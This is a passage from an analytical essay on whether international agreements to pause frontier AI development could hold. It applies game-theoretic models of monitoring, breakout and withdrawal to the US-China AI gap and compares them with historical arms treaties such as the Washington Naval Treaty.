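Without inspectors, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country pauses, a country's payoff is 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing. If the other advances, the payoffs are 1.0 and 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

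Discovering a breakout helps only if the country that discovers it would rather race than wait. Here it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. That preference depends on how dangerous a race looks. The table's 40 percent risk of catastrophe is Gan's guess at what governments believe, but in the wider scenario an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, the leader would prefer to wait until 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable, and the agreement would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Governments that sign an agreement because they fear a race may therefore find it hard to enforce by threatening to race.

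The agreement fares no better if states believe a full-speed run carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but pausing gains so little over racing that the agreement collapses almost at once at Gan's price for monitoring.

### How much detection is enough

In the game, inspectors discover a secret breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* findings per month. Suppose the response window is *w* months. The chance that they find nothing in that time is e^{−mw}. A country that advances gets 3.2 if they find nothing and falls back to 1.0 if they catch it, so it does at least as well by complying when

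2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^{−mw} + 1.0 × (1 − e^{−mw})

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^{−mw}. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. It compares an undetected breakout's advantage over a race (2.2) with the agreement's advantage over a race (1.5). The comparison leaves out the monitoring cost because both countries have already paid it.

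At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so *w* is 12 and *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that rate inspectors make one finding every 31 months on average and have a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to deter the follower because a successful breakout adds only 0.7 to its payoff, while getting caught subtracts 1.5.

But a country that broke out anyway, perhaps because its leaders had misjudged the odds, would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than either country in Gan's example would pay for. With a 12-month window, the most monitoring they would pay for gives a slightly less than 50 percent chance of detection.

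### The price of monitoring

Detection at a rate of *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. At the start, that takes away 0.86 of the 1.5 that each gains from the agreement. Neither would accept a loss above 1.5, because it would then be better off racing, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

The monitoring needed rises as the response window *w* shrinks, and it reaches the limit when *w* falls to 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months with unrounded inputs. Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time starts well above the critical window but falls during the pause because compute keeps growing.

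| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the agreement would be worth less to each country than the 1.0 it gets from a race, and both would refuse to pay.

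The date varies considerably with the inputs. The agreement lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a discovery, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. Halving the price of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. Gan also considers a verified promise that both countries will do the same safety research. If this cut the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent, the agreement would last until month 25.5.

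Gan's price of 27 is illustrative and may be far too high. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo's group estimated that Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Savings that small would hardly lead great powers to abandon an agreement that kept them out of a dangerous race. At a tenth of Gan's price, the critical window shrinks to about three weeks.

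However, Gan counts only the resources that inspection takes. Inspectors also learn things that a rival could use, and Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is a main reason why arms control is rare. Cheaper hardware would not necessarily reduce what inspectors learn. The game also leaves out false alarms, which in practice could start a race that nobody wanted.

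### Unequal shares

So far the two countries have had equal stakes. A leader would probably do better than a follower in an open race, and Gan tests this case by giving the leader a larger share of control, both in a race and under the agreement. The table applies Gan's formulas to each country.

| Country and its share of control | Both pause | Both race | Unanswered breakout | Chance of detection that deters it |
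| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, 60% | 2.86 | 1.24 | 3.2 | 17% |
| Leader, 55% | 2.68 | 1.12 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Either, 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Follower, 45% | 2.32 | 0.88 | 3.2 | 38% |
| Follower, 40% | 2.14 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 43% |

A smaller share lowers what the follower gets from both pausing and racing, but it would still win everything if it broke out and the leader did not respond. It therefore has more to gain by breaking out of an agreement that locks in its smaller share. It also gains less by pausing instead of racing, so it will pay less for the monitoring that would deter a breakout.

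With the leader at 55 percent, these two effects together raise the critical window from 6.89 to 8.94 months, and the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. With the leader at 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. Meanwhile, the leader becomes easier to deter.

Gan keeps the leader's response window fixed at 12 months here. If the window shrinks as compute grows, as in the formula for a leader's sprint, the leader can become the harder country to deter. With equal shares, and a lead that becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the leader ends the agreement at month 12.4. Under the same formulas, a leader with 55 percent would not end it until about month 17, but the follower would end it at month 10.8. In this game, a fairly small inequality is enough to make the follower the harder country to deter.

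The leader could reduce the follower's temptation by making the agreement more generous. If the leader has 55 percent and hands over benefits worth 0.06, about 2 percent of what it gets from a mutual pause, both countries gain 1.5 from the agreement, and by Gan's formulas it lasts until about month 15. Concessions of up to about 0.35 would extend it to nearly two years, but larger ones would make the leader too hard to deter. The leader has to make the concessions here because the laggard gets less out of the agreement, whereas in the simple calculation the laggard had to make them to keep the leader in.

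### Why a weak laggard might stay anyway

In the simple calculation, by contrast, a far laggard stayed in the agreement because it had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, while the leader had a reason to leave. In Gan's model, the follower is more tempted to leave because a breakout that nobody answers is certain to give it control, however weak it was at the start. Its weakness affects only its share in an open race and the time it needs to catch up.

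That assumption suits a close rival that could gain something lasting from a temporary lead, but not a country that would overtake a paused leader and still lose the race once the leader restarted, as Gan's follower does.

The two approaches fit together once an undetected breakout can fail. Suppose it gives the follower control with probability *s*, and otherwise leaves it in an open race. A follower with a 45 percent share would then stay, even with no inspectors at all, as long as

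3.2*s* + 0.88 × (1 − *s*) ≤ 2.32

This holds for any *s* up to 62 percent. For a country with a 10 percent share, the threshold is only 32 percent because the agreement gives it so little. A far laggard with a one-in-ten chance is below both thresholds, so it stays in the agreement even without inspection.

A laggard's breakout would also be easier to detect. If the laggard needed 48 months to reach the frontier, inspectors would have four times as long as they have with Gan's follower, and monitoring that detects a 12-month breakout 32 percent of the time would detect this one 78 percent of the time.

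A close rival's *s* may be well above 62 percent, or its government may believe it is. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in front tends to think things are going fine. He expects China to want one once it concludes that it can't catch up, but says it may keep believing for a long time that it can. If China does overrate its chances, deterring it would take more monitoring than its true chances required.

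### Leaving openly, with notice

Gan's game has no exit clause, but we can use its payoffs to estimate what an open withdrawal would bring. The others would know at once and could restart on the same day, so the country that left would be in a race worth 1.0. Even a leader certain to win that race would get only 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 it gets from an equal agreement. It would leave only if it thought the risk of catastrophe in a race was below about 34 percent. The leader in the simple calculation was willing to leave because its race carried only a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

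An open exit would be much more attractive if other states were unlikely to respond. Kokotajlo describes how this could happen under Plan A. After several good years, a new American president who favours AI takes office, researchers have made real progress on controlling AI, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this but are not frightened enough to wreck their economies to stop the United States, so it goes ahead and they hope for the best.

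A notice period gives the others time to prepare for such an exit. The treaty text published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, after giving the treaty's inspectorate 12 months' notice (Article XV). In that time the inspectorate must be able to certify that the departing state will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. As in the MIRI draft, the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The other parties may still act against it afterwards if they find credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

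A government that complied would no longer have the means to race. It would be free of inspections and membership, which might satisfy a country with no AI ambitions, but a leader or close rival that wanted to advance would never leave this way. Such a state would either refuse certification and risk attack, or stay in and cheat.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a cap on training compute and that they cannot switch off one another's AI. In his example, a non-signatory that was once far behind buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of their limits before the data centre is finished. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months,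 and the quickest planned gigawatt-scale site is due to take twelve.

This laggard was never in the agreement, so it is not leaving it. Finke's notice period is for a leader that wants to leave in time to stay ahead, while the 12 months in *Article XV* protect the remaining parties from the one that leaves. Finke's period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements.

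Finke's reasoning depends on where the cap is set. He assumes that it roughly equals what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, and he notes that smaller sites could be quicker to build. Under MIRI's much lower cap, a laggard would need a cluster of perhaps 1,000 chips, which it might install in existing buildings well within the four months. Finke acknowledges that his argument also fails if the signatories can detect the chips before they arrive or block their sale.

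A long notice period can also make the race that follows faster, because compute keeps growing during it. Under Gan's assumptions, a departing state could do research twice as fast after a year's notice, and about a quarter faster after four months. *Article XV* avoids this by removing the chips.

It could also leave a compliant leader exposed. In Gan's example, a follower that breaks out a year into the pause overtakes the leader in 8.6 months. If the leader's only lawful response were to give 12 months' notice, it would still be bound by the limits for more than three months after being overtaken. The treaty text relies on sabotage or force against the violator. An agreement that relied on a threat to restart development would have to let parties suspend the limits as soon as inspectors proved a violation.

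Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes leave a treaty that has no exit clause because circumstances have fundamentally changed. One likely case, he says, is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. A laggard's progress could thus give the leader a legal ground for leaving. Finke also warns that the less freedom an agreement leaves its parties, the more likely they are to violate it, so strict exit terms may lead some states to break the agreement secretly instead of withdrawing openly.

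### Disabling compute if the agreement fails

Under Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction, each side could disable the other's data centres if the deal collapsed, but only those built after the deal. Plan A suggests using chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code, or putting data centres in third countries close to the rival. The data centres' owners would destroy the equipment before letting the rival capture it. Kokotajlo would use both methods, and wants to avoid missile strikes on either country's home territory.

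*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), a post by one of the plan's co-authors, adds that each side would keep a reserve of chips that would survive the deal's collapse. The reserves would be small and reflect the balance of power before the deal. A leader would then restart with its old advantage, and a laggard would not face a leader whose compute had multiplied during the deal. This would remove most of the speed that a long pause adds to a later sprint, but only once cheating was discovered. Until then, a state cheating inside its declared data centres could use everything it had built.

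For those data centres, the plan relies on very fast detection. Laboratories would publish their research clusters' logs as the work happened, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot a violation immediately. Kokotajlo says monthly audits would leave a laboratory a month between visits to do as it liked. In Gan's terms, publishing the logs greatly raises *m* for declared compute but does little to reveal a hidden site, which has to be small to stay hidden.

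The threat to destroy compute has the same weakness as the threat to restart. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez raised an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson with Kokotajlo. A country that punishes a violation loses its own data centres when the other side retaliates, and in the 2030s these might support much of its economy. A state under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but a state responding to a violation could keep its economy by doing nothing, and a violator might count on that.

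Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge but regards it as useful, because it would stop governments from destroying compute over a tariff dispute while leaving them able to do so to stop something they feared more. That argument is reasonable for a blatant bid for dominance, but it leaves room for violations that are dangerous but not obviously so. The threat would also be less credible from the country that depended more on AI, probably the leader.

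Friedman objects that deliberately making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable, and that host countries would have their own interests. Kokotajlo accepts that negotiations over who could destroy what might fail.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres while letting software improve. If that deal broke down, both sides would need time to build more compute before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant. He prefers Plan A partly because governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm. A better algorithm would also be easier for a laggard to copy and take with it when it left the agreement.

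The co-author's post compares the group's 50 percent estimate that the deal collapses or seriously weakens with a chance of around 20 percent that a hidden project overtakes those keeping to the deal, or comes close enough to force them to act. These are personal estimates, and the post rates a breakdown as the slightly less harmful outcome. If the estimates are roughly right, an agreement needs protection against open collapse at least as much as against cheating, and inspectors can do much less about a collapse.

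### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two uses of AI chips with a built-in security processor. In a verification agreement, the chips give other states proof of how their owners have used them, but do not stop anyone from breaking the rules. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as a training run above the cap, and accept new rules only if all or most of the parties have signed them.

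Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than rules built into chips, even though a government cannot leave built-in rules at will. If one state breaks a verification agreement, the others see it quickly and can drop the limits on their own chips the same day, so the violator gains little by moving first. If one state finds a way around built-in rules, the others may need some time to unlock their own chips, and the violator builds up a lead while they do.

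They see a case for built-in rules only if a state could win outright, or do catastrophic damage, within hours of breaking the limits, because nobody would then have time to respond to a report. They don't consider this plausible at present.

Parties to an agreement that relies on verification keep large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a collapse could set off a sudden and very dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger could discourage states from leaving, since it raises the chance of catastrophe in their formula.

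Their comparison treats the parties as equals, but the choice looks different for a leader and a laggard. A leader that would probably win even if everyone restarted on the same day has little to fear from quick detection, so verification does little to keep it in the agreement. Rules built into the chips would keep it in for longer. A state that can make its own chips could still leave by producing new ones without the locks, but slowly enough that others would have time to react, and a laggard that imports its chips would not have this option.

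Yet a laggard might gain the most from a flaw in the locks. Finding one depends more on skilled engineers than on chips, and a software flaw might unlock a whole country's stock at once. If the agreement also required every party to sign updates, the laggard could withhold its signature and leave the leader's chips restricted or, once their software expired, unusable. The leader could not then restart, which would give the laggard an advantage it otherwise lacks. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the parties, or even one, extend the life of the existing software. This would keep the leader's chips running but not unlock them, and in Gan's example a leader that needs even two months to restart loses eight months of the agreement's life.

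## How a changing gap changes who wants to leave

A government that is content with an agreement today may still want to leave if it expects the terms to suit it less in a few years. A leader whose lead is shrinking could prefer to race now, while it would probably win. A laggard that is gaining on the leader would rather wait, because its chances are improving. Political scientists have studied the same choice in decisions to go to war.

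### Acting while still ahead

War destroys part of what two states are fighting over, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states sometimes fight anyway, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is, because nobody can hold them to their promises. A state that is growing stronger can promise its declining rival a generous share for years to come, but once it is strong it will gain by demanding more. The declining state expects this, so it may fight while its chances are still good.

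Let *k* be the share of the value that a war destroys, and *h* the amount by which the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

*h* × (1 − *k*) > *k*

The left side is what the rising state gains by becoming stronger, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the value and the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to it. If its chance will soon fall to 30 percent, the rising state could later get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting and would accept no less. That would leave the declining state 0.44, so it does better to fight now. If its chance will fall only to 40 percent, it can expect to keep 0.52 and prefers peace.

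Quitting an agreement in order to race resembles an attack in this model, with the chance of catastrophe replacing the share that war destroys. The table applies Powell's condition on that basis, assuming that the winner of a race takes everything and that the agreement itself carries no risk.

| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Fall in the leader's chance of winning that would make it race first |
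| --- | --- |
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 |
| 20% | More than 25 |
| 30% | More than 43 |
| 50% | No fall is large enough |

A leader that expected its chance of winning to drop from 90 to 60 percent would leave if it put the risk of catastrophe below about 23 percent. If it put the risk higher, fear of the race would keep it in the agreement in this case too, even if it were sure it was losing ground.

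Two conditions limit how far this applies to AI. First, leaving the agreement must give the leader a decisive lead. An attack in Powell's model lets a state lock in its share, but racing only postpones a leader's decline if its new lead isn't decisive. Second, the decline must be fast. When power shifts slowly, the parties can adjust the terms as they go, and the leader never loses enough at once to justify a dangerous race.

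An agreement could still weaken a leader fairly quickly. Suppose a limit halves the leader's speed but doesn't slow the follower, as might happen with a cap that only the leader has reached. By Gan's simple catch-up formula, the gap halves within a year and eventually settles at about 37 percent of its original size. The follower never overtakes the leader and breaks no rule. But if the leader then halted completely, the follower would need less than 7 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader's position can also weaken while the gap stays the same, as the follower's stock of chips grows. Gan contrasts this hidden decline with the shifts that Powell describes.

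A state's promise is more credible if it would be physically hard to break. Plan A attempts this with small reserves of chips, which would restore the old balance of power if the deal collapsed. These reserves would reassure a leader that expected its rival to build more data centres during the deal, but not one that worried that its rival's researchers would catch up.

Powell also considers bargaining over sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Each concession strengthens the other side, which can then demand more. The political scientist James Fearon had shown that this need not lead to war if each concession shifts the balance of power only a little, but Powell finds that a large, sudden shift still can. A leader that wanted to share its technology to keep a laggard in an agreement would therefore be safer publishing methods gradually than handing over the weights of its best model.

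*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises Monteiro's work with Alexandre Debs, which holds that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, and that peace would hold if rivals could see those investments perfectly. A state would not make an investment big enough to upset the balance, because it would provoke an attack. In an AI agreement, a laggard's stockpile of undeclared chips would be such an investment. Inspections could deter the laggard from building one, but could not stop it from catching up by legal means.

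### A laggard that expects to overtake

In Powell's model, a rising state has a strong reason to keep the peace because it will be stronger later. A laggard that was gaining on the leader under an agreement would likewise have little reason to leave until it reached the permitted frontier. Its rise would stop there, leaving it nearly equal to the leader with nothing more to gain by waiting. The agreement might therefore be most at risk just as the parties reached parity.

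The same reasoning could stop a laggard from signing at all. A government that expected to overtake the leader in an open race would see a ceiling as keeping it in second place. It would want to sign only if it expected to fall further behind.

But rising states do not always wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that Germany and Japan were weak but growing when they went to war in the 1930s and 1940s, which models like Powell's do not predict. They criticise earlier work for leaving out how a country's growth depends on the international economy. A laggard that imports its chips depends on other countries in this way. If the leader can cut off the supply, the laggard can't be sure that waiting will make it stronger. A new export control could therefore make a member that had been willing to wait want to leave while it still has a stock of chips.

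### When the parties are nearly equal

Between near equals, the advantage of moving first can break an agreement even if neither is gaining on the other. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that decides not to strike gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose two equal powers each think a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If starting first would raise a country's chance of winning from 50 percent to more than about 56 percent, no division of the benefits would satisfy both. With a 30 percent risk, that threshold rises to about 71 percent.

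Gan's game takes a different approach and gives a similar result. The table covers the same five followers as the catch-up comparison, all six months behind the leader. The monitoring figures are the number of findings per month inspectors would need at the start of the pause to deter a secret breakout.

| Compute that would match the follower's own research, as a share of the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Monitoring needed, relative to the main case | Month in which the agreement ends |
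| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% (main case) | 81% | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 2.0 | Never starts |
| 100% | 0% | 2.7 | Never starts |

The last two followers catch up in less than the critical window of 6.89 months, so in those cases the two countries would not pay for enough monitoring. In this game, a follower that depends on the leader is therefore a safer partner than one with a strong research programme.

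The price of monitoring matters a great deal for these closer rivals. At half the price, an agreement between the leader and the follower with equal compute could start, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about 5 months. At a tenth of the price, it would last about 34 months of the 36-month pause, provided the leader could restart its programme quickly after a discovery. If restarting took one month, the agreement would end around month 18.

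Powell describes a related case in which a state fights because permanent deterrence costs more than trying to remove the threat. A halt intended to last for decades would need inspectors for just as long. A party could come to prefer the race to paying for them, but only if inspections cost far more than the Plan A group expects.

A longer lead can make up for a smaller advantage in compute. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, an agreement between rivals with equal compute can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. These figures use Gan's high price for monitoring. At a tenth of that price, a lead of about three weeks would be enough even with equal compute.

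If two countries have the same capability, neither has a gap to close. Any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so monitoring cannot detect the cheating before the cheater leads. An agreement between equals can work only if being slightly ahead is worth little. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 9 months, until month 5.7. If 6 months are enough, the agreement never starts. People who think a few months' lead in AI would be decisive therefore have good reason to doubt that two equal powers could agree to stop.

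More equal stakes make the agreement last longer, whereas more equal strength shortens it. When Gan gives the follower 55 percent of the control and the leader 45, the agreement lasts until month 25.7, because the follower, which has the shorter catch-up time, has more to lose by cheating. In practice, a country that was close behind in capability would probably also get a larger share in a race. Gan notes that these two effects would work against each other but does not link them in the model. A narrowing gap might therefore shorten the agreement less than the table suggests.

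### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's main measure of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The data cover models up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the average is weak evidence about the gap in 2026. Finke also assumes a lead of about seven months, and warns that even a small change in it may greatly affect the terms governments would accept. A leader further ahead could insist that the limits end only when AI had become safer, even if that was harder to verify than a fixed end date.

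More recent data show a shorter lag, but for a different group of models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. China's Moonshot AI and DeepSeek release large open-weight models, so this is some evidence that China's lag is now near the low end of its earlier range. The four-month figure does not measure the gap between the countries, though, because American developers also release open models and Chinese developers may keep some models private.

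By contrast, an American government evaluation concluded that Chinese models were losing ground. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far, but it did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. CAISI may be biased because it is an agency of one of the two competitors, but its result carries some weight because private tests are harder to train for than published ones.

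Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was ahead by just 2.7 percent in March 2026. This contradicts Epoch's finding that every frontier model was American, so the two groups must be ranking models differently. If the top models all score about the same, a small percentage difference in score could also be consistent with a lag of several months.

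Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reopened the argument. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted results on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A company chooses which results to publish, and CAISI's experience with DeepSeek is a reason to discount such comparisons.

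Together, these measures suggest a gap of roughly four to eight months. It may have narrowed a little in 2026, but the evidence conflicts and nobody has shown a steady trend. All the measures compare models that companies have released or let others test, so they miss any lead that American laboratories have in models they keep private.

None of them measures how fast China could advance without American work to copy, which mattered most in Gan's model. Under Gan's high estimate of the burden of monitoring, a seven-month lead would fall just short of what an agreement needs if China had half of America's compute and learned nothing from American laboratories. If China depended mainly on what it learned from them, the same lead would give ample time at the start. The chip controls that Washington tightened in November are meant to keep China's compute low, and if they work, they should also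 make it easier to hold China to an agreement.

China could reduce its compute disadvantage in other ways. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He noted that in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought that American laboratories would soon have algorithms worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in compute, and that China could easily steal them. If he is right on both points, China has reason to expect its position to improve, and so to refuse a ceiling.

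### What people on each side say

The official positions of the United States and China fit their ranks in AI. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Days later in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international cooperation, technology sharing and common governance. A country that is behind would gain from shared technology whatever it thought about the dangers of AI, so the plan is weak evidence that China would accept a cap on its own development.

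Washington has since become more willing to talk, but Bessent's remarks in November show that it still aims to stay ahead. It has not committed to any limit that would require it to give something up.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and is behind, so it would gain if others slowed down while it sped up. They think American courts would enforce a treaty in the United States, while the Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. As evidence, they cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet violations of arms treaties.

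Dodge and Hochberg also assume that inspectors could not detect the cheating, because the same AI model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no visible change. This is a good objection to limits on how people use AI, but a much weaker one to limits on training, which needs chips and electricity that inspectors can look for.

They recommend that the United States deny China chips, factory equipment and cloud computing instead. They cite estimates, in a section they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years. Powell's declining state faces a similar deadline. Washington could use the time to press its lead, as they advise, or to bargain for a verified limit while it still has chips to offer or withhold.

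Kyle Chan, who studies China's industrial policy, testified to the House committee on China that Chinese policymakers were not trying to build AGI but wanted to apply AI across manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He said the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the American ones. A government with those aims would gain relatively little from winning a race to superintelligence, and should be easier to keep in an agreement that left it free to use existing AI. But China's military also wants AI, and the government's aims could change if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close.

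Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that take advanced AI seriously enough to sign it would realise that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. He argues that in a tight race, breaking out would be too easy and states would be too afraid that others would do it. Gan's results for near equals support part of this argument.

His treatment of treaties is only a paragraph long, though, and leaves out much of what could make one work. Inspections, monitoring of cloud providers and controls built into chips could all make breakout harder. Governments that understood superintelligence as well as he supposes would also understand the danger of an all-out race, and might prefer a share of the benefits and a say in decisions to a gamble on winning. They could begin with something narrower than a full halt, just as the United States and the Soviet Union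 limited missile defences in the middle of the Cold War.

Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States and its allies build a healthy lead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as Washington did with nuclear non-proliferation. He says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead could make a great difference. The measured gap with China is much closer to two months than to two years. Trying to widen the gap first would also give Beijing the strongest reason to race before any rules existed.

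## Which states have left arms treaties, and what they gained

No state has signed an agreement to limit AI development, but both leaders and laggards have left arms treaties. In the 1930s Japan left a naval treaty that held it to a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's. The United States has since left two missile treaties while it was the world's strongest military power, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it had tested a nuclear weapon.

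### How often states withdraw

Withdrawal is more common than these famous cases suggest. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. From 1975 onwards, a state left some treaty about once every ten days. Only 3.5 percent of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member this way, so the exits are concentrated in a few agreements. Many are routine, such as when a state drops an obsolete commitment or replaces an old agreement with a revised one.

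A government may leave a treaty because voters or interest groups have turned against it, or because its obligations have grown. Some governments leave to gain bargaining power. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, stopped funding them, and rejoined both after they had changed. Helfer's count leaves out threats to leave and withdrawal notices that states retracted before they took effect, so it understates how often governments use withdrawal to bargain.

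A state that leaves a treaty openly gives the other parties a warning that secret cheating would not. But it breaks no law, the remaining parties cannot use the treaty's own penalties against it, and its reputation usually suffers less than if it had cheated. They can still exclude it from trade or punish it by other means, and the MIRI draft relies on such measures.

Most treaties let a member withdraw without giving a reason, but arms treaties usually require one. The standard clause allows withdrawal if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised a state's "supreme interests". As Helfer notes, the departing state decides for itself whether that has happened.

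Finke surveyed the exit clauses of eight agreements, or groups of related agreements, on weapons and the environment. None specifies when a treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. They mainly cover states that want to leave before then. Members have formally left four of the eight. Japan and North Korea each left one, and the United States left two, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. It later rejoined the Paris agreement and then gave notice again that it would leave.

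Some states stop complying with a treaty without leaving it, so a count of exits misses them. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which capped long-range nuclear weapons, but did not withdraw.

### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the five largest naval powers agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

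Japan was therefore a close rival held at 60 percent of the leaders' strength. Its navy had wanted 70 percent, because some of its strategists thought an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 percent larger than the defender's. With a 70 percent limit, the American fleet would have been 43 percent larger than Japan's, but with the 60 percent limit it was 67 percent larger.

Japan still had good reasons to accept. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), American shipyards could outbuild Japan's, and Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō thought the ratio would help Japan by keeping the stronger powers "tied down". Japan also obtained a ban on new fortifications in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and other Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.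 Japan, the laggard, gained from the cap because the United States would otherwise have pulled further ahead.

Many Japanese naval officers looked only at the lower ratio the treaty gave Japan. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. Ambassador Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system. He said Japan did not intend to build up its navy and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had refused.

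His assurance about the navy proved unreliable. In 1936, while the limits still applied, the American naval attaché in Tokyo warned that Japan had drawn up plans for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons, according to NavWeaps, a naval history site. Finke worries that AI developers who expected a limit to lapse would use its last years to prepare, and Japan did much the same with battleships. In February 1936, rebel soldiers murdered Finance Minister Takahashi Korekiyo, Japan's most prominent opponent of higher naval spending.

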